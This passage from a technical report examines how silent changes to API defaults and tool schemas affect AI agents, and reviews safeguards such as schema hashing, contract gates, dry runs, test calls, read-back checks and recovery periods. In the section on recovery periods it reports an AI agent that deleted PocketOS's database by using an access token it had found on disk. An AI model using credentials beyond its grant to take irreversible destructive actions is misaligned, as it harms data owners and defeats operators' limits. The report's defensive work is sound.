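None of these grades reflects what the field controls. Hasura, which makes software for GraphQL APIs, gives the example of a product list whose default limit rises from 10 to 20, so that old queries return more products than expected. GraphQL.js would give that change the same grade as one that made sending emails the default. An operator can check the graded changes against the list of consequential fields from the explicit-value rule. A changed default for a field on that list would stop the agent until someone had reviewed it. A changed page size could wait, unless the agent acts on what is missing from the results it reads.

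### Hash comparison

A simpler method detects a change without trying to understand it. ai-tool-guard's *MCP Drift Detection* describes a program that turns each tool's name and schema into a hash, a short code that is practically certain to change if the text does. The program first puts the schema's fields into a standard order, so rearranging them doesn't change the hash. The operator stores the hash after reviewing the tool, and the program computes a new one before each run of the agent. If the two differ, the operator can block the run.

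This check would have caught GitHub's new default, which appeared in the schema, and Azure's new option. Nobody has to foresee the type of change, so the check has no gap like the one for input objects. It would also stop the agent if someone only corrected a spelling mistake in an argument's description.

| Tool | A changed default | A new optional input |
|---|---|---|
| GraphQL.js | Dangerous, for an argument | Dangerous |
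| Apollo GraphQL | Potentially affected, if a recorded operation omits the value | Safe |
| oastools | Warning | Information |
| ai-tool-guard | Different hash, if the schema declares the default | Different hash |

Frequent alarms are a drawback of hash checks. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues compared, tool schemas changed about twice per release, but only one of the changes that kept every old call valid was a changed default. An operator who relied on hashes alone would have had to find that one among hundreds of other edits, and might well have started approving changes without reading them.

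The program gives the reviewer little help with this. Its alert names the server and the tool, and shows the first 12 characters of the old and new hashes. The stored record contains the hash, the date and the tool's name, but not the old schema, and nobody can recover the schema from its hash. The operator should therefore save the whole schema with the hash, so that a comparison tool can show what changed.

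ai-tool-guard's hash covers the schema but not the tool's general description, so a default stated only in that description could change without an alarm. Neither hashing nor comparison can detect a change that appears in no published text, such as DBHub's read-only fix. Both also examine the tool at one moment, so if the operator runs the check when the agent starts, a hosted server can still change its default later.

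### ToolContractGate's test results

In *ToolContractGate* (October 2026), the operator writes a contract for each tool that states the permitted versions, the input schema, the strongest side effect allowed and a hash of the approved OpenAPI file. A program checks each request against the contract and recommends whether to allow it, allow it with a warning, hold it for review or block it.

Sachin Gupta tested the program on 45 synthetic cases containing 35 faults. The full program detected all 35, while schema validation alone detected eight: four ordinary schema violations, two invalid options and two missing required fields. The other 27 included calls to the wrong tool, requests for an outdated version and missing permissions, none of which can be detected from the format of the arguments. When Gupta turned off the version check, the program missed three faults.

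These results show that a schema check leaves out much that an operator can easily test for. They provide little evidence about silent changes, because none of the 12 fault types in *ToolContractGate* is a changed default or a new optional field.

The hash in the contract offers limited protection. The program compares it with the operator's saved copy of the OpenAPI file, so it can detect damage to that copy but not a change the provider makes only to its service. The program also makes this comparison only at startup. When Gupta edited a file while the program was running, the program's decisions stayed the same until a restart. Turning off the hash check changed none of the 45 results, because no case involved an altered file.

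Missing values are a problem here too. If a request doesn't declare its side effect, *ToolContractGate* skips that comparison. If a contract requires confirmation, the program flags a request only if it is explicitly marked as unconfirmed, so a request that omits the field passes. An operator would have to apply the explicit-value rule to the safeguard's own input by making both fields compulsory.

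The program also allowed all ten safe cases. Even if those were a random sample of real calls, the false alarm rate could be as high as 26%, because a program with that rate would still allow all ten about 5% of the time. Gupta acknowledges that the sample is too small to reveal rare mistakes and proposes tests on real traffic.

The tests don't cover services whose behaviour changes while their declarations stay the same. For these, Gupta suggests probing the tool's behaviour and monitoring what happens when it runs.

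## Checks on what the call would do or has done

Sending the call to a spare database would have shown in a minute that one DBHub release altered the data and the other refused. Comparing the two releases' tool descriptions would not have revealed this difference. *RESTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written API tests, gives the general reason, which is that an OpenAPI file lists addresses, parameters and response formats but not how the service behaves. In the earlier notation, a specification describes *a* and perhaps part of *D*, while an observed call shows the effect E_w(a). The observer doesn't need to know in advance which default or meaning might change.

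### What a dry run evaluates

A dry run is a request for a service to report what a call would do without doing it. The term means quite different things in different services.

In Kubernetes, a caller can add `?dryRun=All` to a request that creates, changes or deletes something. The server then fills in the defaults, validates the request and runs its admission rules, but stores nothing. It returns the finished object, so a Pod sent without a `restartPolicy` comes back with `Always`. An operator's safeguard can then judge the request as the server completed it, instead of guessing at the defaults. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, from the documentation for Knative, which runs on top of Kubernetes, recommends dry runs for previewing defaults.

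AWS's `DryRun` tells the caller much less. AWS's *RunInstances* explains that, for a request to start a virtual machine, `DryRun` checks only whether the caller has permission. It always returns an error code, either `DryRunOperation` if the real call would be allowed or `UnauthorizedOperation` if not. The same page lists many defaults that these codes don't reflect. For instance, a machine that shuts itself down only stops, unless the caller chose `terminate`. If AWS made `terminate` the default, the dry run would return the same code as before.

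`DryRun` also differs between AWS's own services. In its encryption key service, it checks the call's parameters as well as permissions. According to AWS's *Testing your permissions*, these dry runs are charged as normal requests and count towards the same quota. AWS added `DryRun` to Kinesis, its data streaming service, on September 1, 2026. There it checks whether a request would succeed, and does so without reading or writing data, according to Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026).

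Stripe's equivalent is the call described in *Create a preview invoice*, which returns the pending charges, discounts and prorations for a new or changed subscription without creating an invoice. For the customer in the billing example who moves back from the $20 plan to the $10 plan on April 21, a preview should show the $3.34 credit if the subscription is classic and a total of zero if it is flexible. The operator can therefore see the effect of a default that Stripe applied three weeks earlier.

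| Check | What the service evaluates | What the caller gets | Would it reveal a changed default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, `dryRun=All` | Everything up to storage | The finished object | Yes, if the value appears in the object |
| AWS virtual machines, `DryRun` | Permissions | An error code | No |
| AWS encryption keys, `DryRun` | Permissions and parameters | An error message | No |
| Stripe invoice preview | Charges, credits and discounts | A draft of the invoice | Yes, if it changes an amount |

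Stripe's previews return amounts, and for a subscription pause they now also return the state the subscription would have afterwards (Stripe, *Adds support for previewing invoices before pausing a subscription*, 2026).

### Why the real call can differ from its preview

Some differences between a preview and the real call are harmless. Kubernetes generates a new identifier and timestamp for each request, so a comparison has to ignore those fields. Other differences can change the amount billed. Stripe's preview converts currencies at the latest exchange rate, which may change before Stripe creates the real invoice. Prorations also depend on when the change is made, so Stripe advises callers to send the same `proration_date` in the preview and the real update.

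Stripe's preview call has defaults too. If a request specifies neither a subscription nor any items, Stripe previews the next invoice due on any of the customer's subscriptions. An agent that omits the subscription's identifier could therefore check the wrong invoice without noticing. The preview should also use the same API version as the real call, because the default billing mode for a new subscription depends on the version.

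In Kubernetes, much of the work happens after the server stores an object, when controllers act on it, and a dry run doesn't show that work. A dry run of deleting a Deployment presumably returns the same short success message as the real deletion, which doesn't list the Pods. The caller would learn nothing about the `propagationPolicy` default that changed in apps/v1. The object a dry run returns can also be wrong. A Red Hat bug report describes a dry run that showed fields the real call would remove.

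The checks themselves can change. In March 2025 Stripe removed its older call for previewing invoices (*Replaces Upcoming Invoice API methods with the Create Preview Invoice API*, 2025). Stripe declared this a breaking change, so a safeguard built on the old call would fail visibly after the upgrade.

A dry run that silently becomes a real call is much worse. This can happen because the caller requests the dry run with an optional argument. In Kubernetes, `?dryRun=All` is safe, but `?dryRun` with no value carries out the request. *How to initialize a Google Ads Client Service* (Maia, 2021) describes a similar case. Maia set `validate_only` on the client object, as a page for Google's older AdWords API suggested, then used the newer Google Ads API, and the calls changed the real advertising account. Google's support team replied that `validate_only` was available as a field for one of the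 API's methods.

kubectl had a quieter version of the problem. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for dry runs, explains that the command's `--dry-run` flag without a value meant `client`, which only prints the object kubectl would send, without sending it. The server therefore never processes that object, and the user doesn't learn which defaults it would add. The design called for making users choose between `none`, `client` and `server`.

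An operator should therefore try each dry run first on something disposable, and check that nothing happened.

### Test calls on accounts the operator controls

If a service has no dry run, or its dry run only checks permissions, the operator can make the real call somewhere harmless. For the calendar tool with the `notify` argument, this requires a spare calendar and two mailboxes that the company owns. Every hour, a program creates the same draft event, waits for any emails, records what arrived and deletes the event. If the result differs from the stored record, the program stops the agent and alerts someone.

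The program has to check for the effect in the place where it would appear. After creating a repository, it should try to open the link without logging in. After creating a Redis store, it should try to connect from outside the company's network. After deleting a Deployment, it should wait before counting the Pods, because Kubernetes may still be removing them. For a subscription, it can use a test payment method and check the invoice line by line.

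One minimal call would detect many changes, but a small set also helps to locate the cause. Suppose the calendar tool has two consequential fields, `notify` and `visibility`, and the test calls invite the company's own mailboxes. If guests start getting emails, the pattern across four calls narrows down the reason:

| Test call | New default for `notify` | New meaning for `notify: false` | New field that turns emails on |
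|---|---|---|---|
| Omits both fields | Emails | Emails | Emails |
| Omits `notify` only | Emails | Emails | Emails |
| Omits `visibility` only, with `notify: false` | No emails | Emails | Emails |
| Writes both, with `notify: false` | No emails | Emails | Emails |

The last two columns look the same, but the current tool description may show which change occurred. For *n* consequential fields, this design needs *n* + 2 calls: one that omits all of them, *n* that each omit a different field, and one that omits none. It can miss a default that matters only when the caller omits two particular fields out of several.

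The test account also has to resemble the real one. In the `page_size` example, a test account with three invoices would get all three before and after the change, so the test needs an account with at least 51. The account's settings should match too, because the calendar's own visibility setting or the Stripe account's API version may supply the missing value. A provider's test environment may not get a new default on the same day as the live service, so the most realistic test for a payment is probably a small real charge to the company's own card.

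### From comparing versions to comparing with a record

Microsoft developed a systematic form of such testing several years before MCP existed. *Differential Regression Testing for REST APIs* (2019, revised 2020) describes a method that sends the same sequences of requests to different versions of a service and compares the responses. It varies the specification as well as the service, since a change to either can break an old client. Across 17 versions of Azure's networking APIs from 2016 to 2019, the method found five regressions in the official specifications and nine in the services. The comparison had to allow for trivial differences, requests that arrive out of order, and responses that vary by chance.

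Much testing of this kind looks for failures. *REST API Testing in DevOps* (2024), a study of a changing healthcare application, groups regressions by status code, with categories such as success-to-failure, failure-to-success and a shift from one error to another. A call that returned 200 last month and still returns 200 today, but now emails forty guests, fits none of these three. *RESTifAI* (2025) recommends continuous testing because providers update services in the background without notice, but notes that generated tests are often limited by their oracles, the rules that decide whether a result is right. A stored record is a simple oracle, but it can't show that the old result was good. A person should therefore review it once, or the test will treat a default such as GitHub's public repositories as correct.

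Another reason to keep a record is that customers of a hosted service usually can't run the old and new versions side by side. In *ProbeID*, the study that found changed responses in seven of 59 tools, Chen and colleagues store a tool's responses to up to 512 test calls and compare later responses with them. The responses of one tool, a recommender for AWS documentation, drifted until they were completely different from the record after 55 days, though its recorded version hadn't changed.

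They also tested the method in a working agent. They replaced some of its tools with altered ones that kept the old descriptions, and gave it 16 tasks. Without the check, 93 of 1,476 calls returned wrong values, and 15 tasks received at least one. With the check, 20 of 1,159 calls did, affecting nine tasks. The benchmark's success score was perfect either way, so a team watching only that score would have missed the wrong values.

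The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test calls never reached the change. One of them stored data between calls, and the tests asked about data they had never created, much like testing `page_size` on an empty account. If a change affects a share φ of inputs, *m* random test calls include at least one affected input with probability

1 − (1 − φ)^m

If a change affects one input in twenty, eight calls have a 34% chance of revealing it, and 59 calls have a 95% chance. Changed defaults are often easier to detect, because many affect every call that omits the field.

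*ProbeID* compares only what a tool returns, and Chen and colleagues restrict the test calls to read-only tools or sandboxes. An operator who is worried about the emails a tool sends has to compare the mailboxes as well.

### How many calls go wrong before the next test

Suppose an agent makes *r* calls an hour and the test runs every *h* hours. If the provider changes the default at a random moment, the next test is on average *h*/2 hours away, so the expected number of affected calls is

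r × h / 2

For an agent that makes 20 such calls an hour, around the clock, this gives:

| Time between tests | Affected calls, on average | At most | Test runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 240 | 480 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 80 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| 6 minutes | 1 | 2 | 240 |

If only 60% of the calls omit the field, as in the earlier test of 1,000 calendar calls, the average for daily tests falls from 240 calls to 144. Slow detection raises the average. A test that waits 15 minutes for emails adds five calls to every row, so testing more often than hourly soon brings little benefit.

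Frequent testing also adds many calls and can be expensive. Four test calls every six minutes come to 960 a day, twice as many as the agent makes. On X, publishing one test post containing a web address every six minutes would cost $48 a day at the current price.

Providers often release changes gradually. Say a share *q* of all requests reaches the new release, chosen at random, and each test run makes one call. Detection then takes *h*(1/*q* − 1/2) hours on average, but only *qr* of the agent's calls go wrong each hour. Multiplying the two gives

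r × h × (1 − q/2)

With daily tests and a release that stays at 10% of requests, the operator would take nine and a half days on average to notice, and 456 calls would go wrong, less than twice the 240 for a full release. A release that goes to some accounts before others is harder to catch, because the test account may be among the last to get it.

Whether 240 affected calls are tolerable depends on what they did. If they created public repositories, a script can make all 240 private within minutes of the alarm, and the remaining harm depends on whether anyone copied the contents first. A wrong charge requires a refund and an apology. If the calls sent emails about an office closure, the alarm can only stop further emails. The operator could queue the agent's messages and release them just after a test passes. A change would then affect them only if it happened in the short gap between the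 test and the release. But with hourly tests and a 15-minute wait for emails, each message would go out about 45 minutes late on average, which would be a problem for anyone trying to arrange a meeting for the same afternoon.

### Reading back after a real call

Reading back checks the agent's actual work, whereas a scheduled test uses a stand-in account. After each call, the agent's software should fetch the object and compare it with what the user wanted, instead of relying on the call's response. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user's report about the hosting company Railway, describes a deletion call that returned `true` even though the storage volume stayed in place and Railway kept billing for it.

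Reading back the settings after a call works best when harm can occur only after a further action. A new GitHub repository is empty, so if the agent checks that it is private before uploading the client's files, a changed default does no damage. Reading back can also expose an explicit value that the service ignored. On the older Azure release, an agent that sent `public-network-access: false` would have found public access enabled in the store's settings.

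Fields that the software hasn't seen before deserve attention too. Suppose the draft event comes back like this, from a calendar provider that has just introduced phone alerts:

```json
{
  "title": "Leeds office: closure options",
  "notify": false,
  "visibility": "private",
  "guestAlerts": "all"
}
```

The response contains everything the manager asked for, plus a new field, `guestAlerts`. Dana and Sam have probably had their alert already, but the software can hold the next forty events until someone looks up the field. Providers often add harmless fields to responses, so users would soon tire of a rule that stopped every agent at every new field. It seems sensible to log all new fields but stop only calls that send messages, spend money or delete things.

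Many consequences never appear in the object that a call returns, such as the emails that Google's calendar tool sends or a charge that a flexible Stripe subscription holds for the next invoice. The software has to check the mailbox, the account balance or the next invoice preview to catch these.

### Permissions, spending caps and mail holds

An operator can also limit what any call may do by restricting the permissions on the agent's credential. If the credential has no permission to delete, a changed default can't make the agent's calls delete anything. AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2* explains that users can't create or modify anything in EC2 until somebody grants them permission for the specific actions.

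Permissions are often too coarse to separate one effect from another. Permission to create a repository may include public ones, and permission to delete a Deployment is probably enough to remove its Pods too, since Kubernetes cleans those up itself. Withholding permissions also makes work for people. An agent that can't delete leaves old test databases running until a person removes them, and one that can't publish needs a person to do it each time. Withholding a permission can also rule out previews, because Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real call. A separate program with that permission could run the preview for the agent.

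Some protections are themselves optional arguments. AWS can protect a virtual machine against termination, but this protection is off by default, so an agent that omits `DisableApiTermination` creates a machine that a later call can destroy.

A spending cap limits the loss from a price rise or a repeated charge. For the agent that posts fifty links a day on X, a cap of $30 a month would be twice what it needed at the pilot price of one cent a post. At 20 cents a post, the agent would reach the cap on the third day. The company would lose $30 instead of $300, but it would publish nothing for the rest of the month. The cap also covers only what the company pays X. To stop an agent from overcharging the company's own customers, the operator would need a separate limit on the invoices the agent creates.

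A mail hold delays outgoing messages for a few minutes so that a person or program can cancel them. It works for emails that an agent sends through the company's own mail server, but it can't stop invitations that the calendar provider sends from its own servers, which are the kind of message a changed notification default produces. The closest substitute for those is to hold the calendar call itself. Both kinds of hold delay urgent messages and require someone to read the queue.

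### Recovery periods and the Railway deletion

A recovery period makes a deletion reversible for a while. It uses storage and delays deletions that should be final, such as erasing personal data at a customer's request. It also has to cover the route the agent uses to delete data.

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Railway, which hosted the database, gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but the agent used the API, with a long-lived access token it had found on disk. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that the API call `volumeDelete` took effect immediately and couldn't be undone. The incident also shows that limiting an agent's own credential can fail if the agent can get hold of a stronger one.

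In *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about another volume deleted that month, a Railway employee told a user that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Anyone who assumed that it also covered their agent would have been wrong.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway recovered PocketOS's data and gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. Roboflow, which provides tools for training image-recognition models, also made deletions recoverable. Its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a Trash that keeps deleted items for 30 days, whereas deletion used to be permanent. Deleting a project still cancels any training in progress, so restoring the project presumably doesn't bring back the interrupted run.

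Both changes make agents safer, and both are changes of meaning as this report uses the term. The call to delete a volume kept its name, but a script that relied on it to erase a customer's data immediately now leaves the data recoverable for 48 hours. A provider could just as easily shorten that period or exempt some calls from it. Operators who depend on a recovery period can include it in their scheduled tests by deleting a volume of their own and restoring it. To confirm the full 48 hours, they would have to wait until shortly before the deadline to restore the volume.
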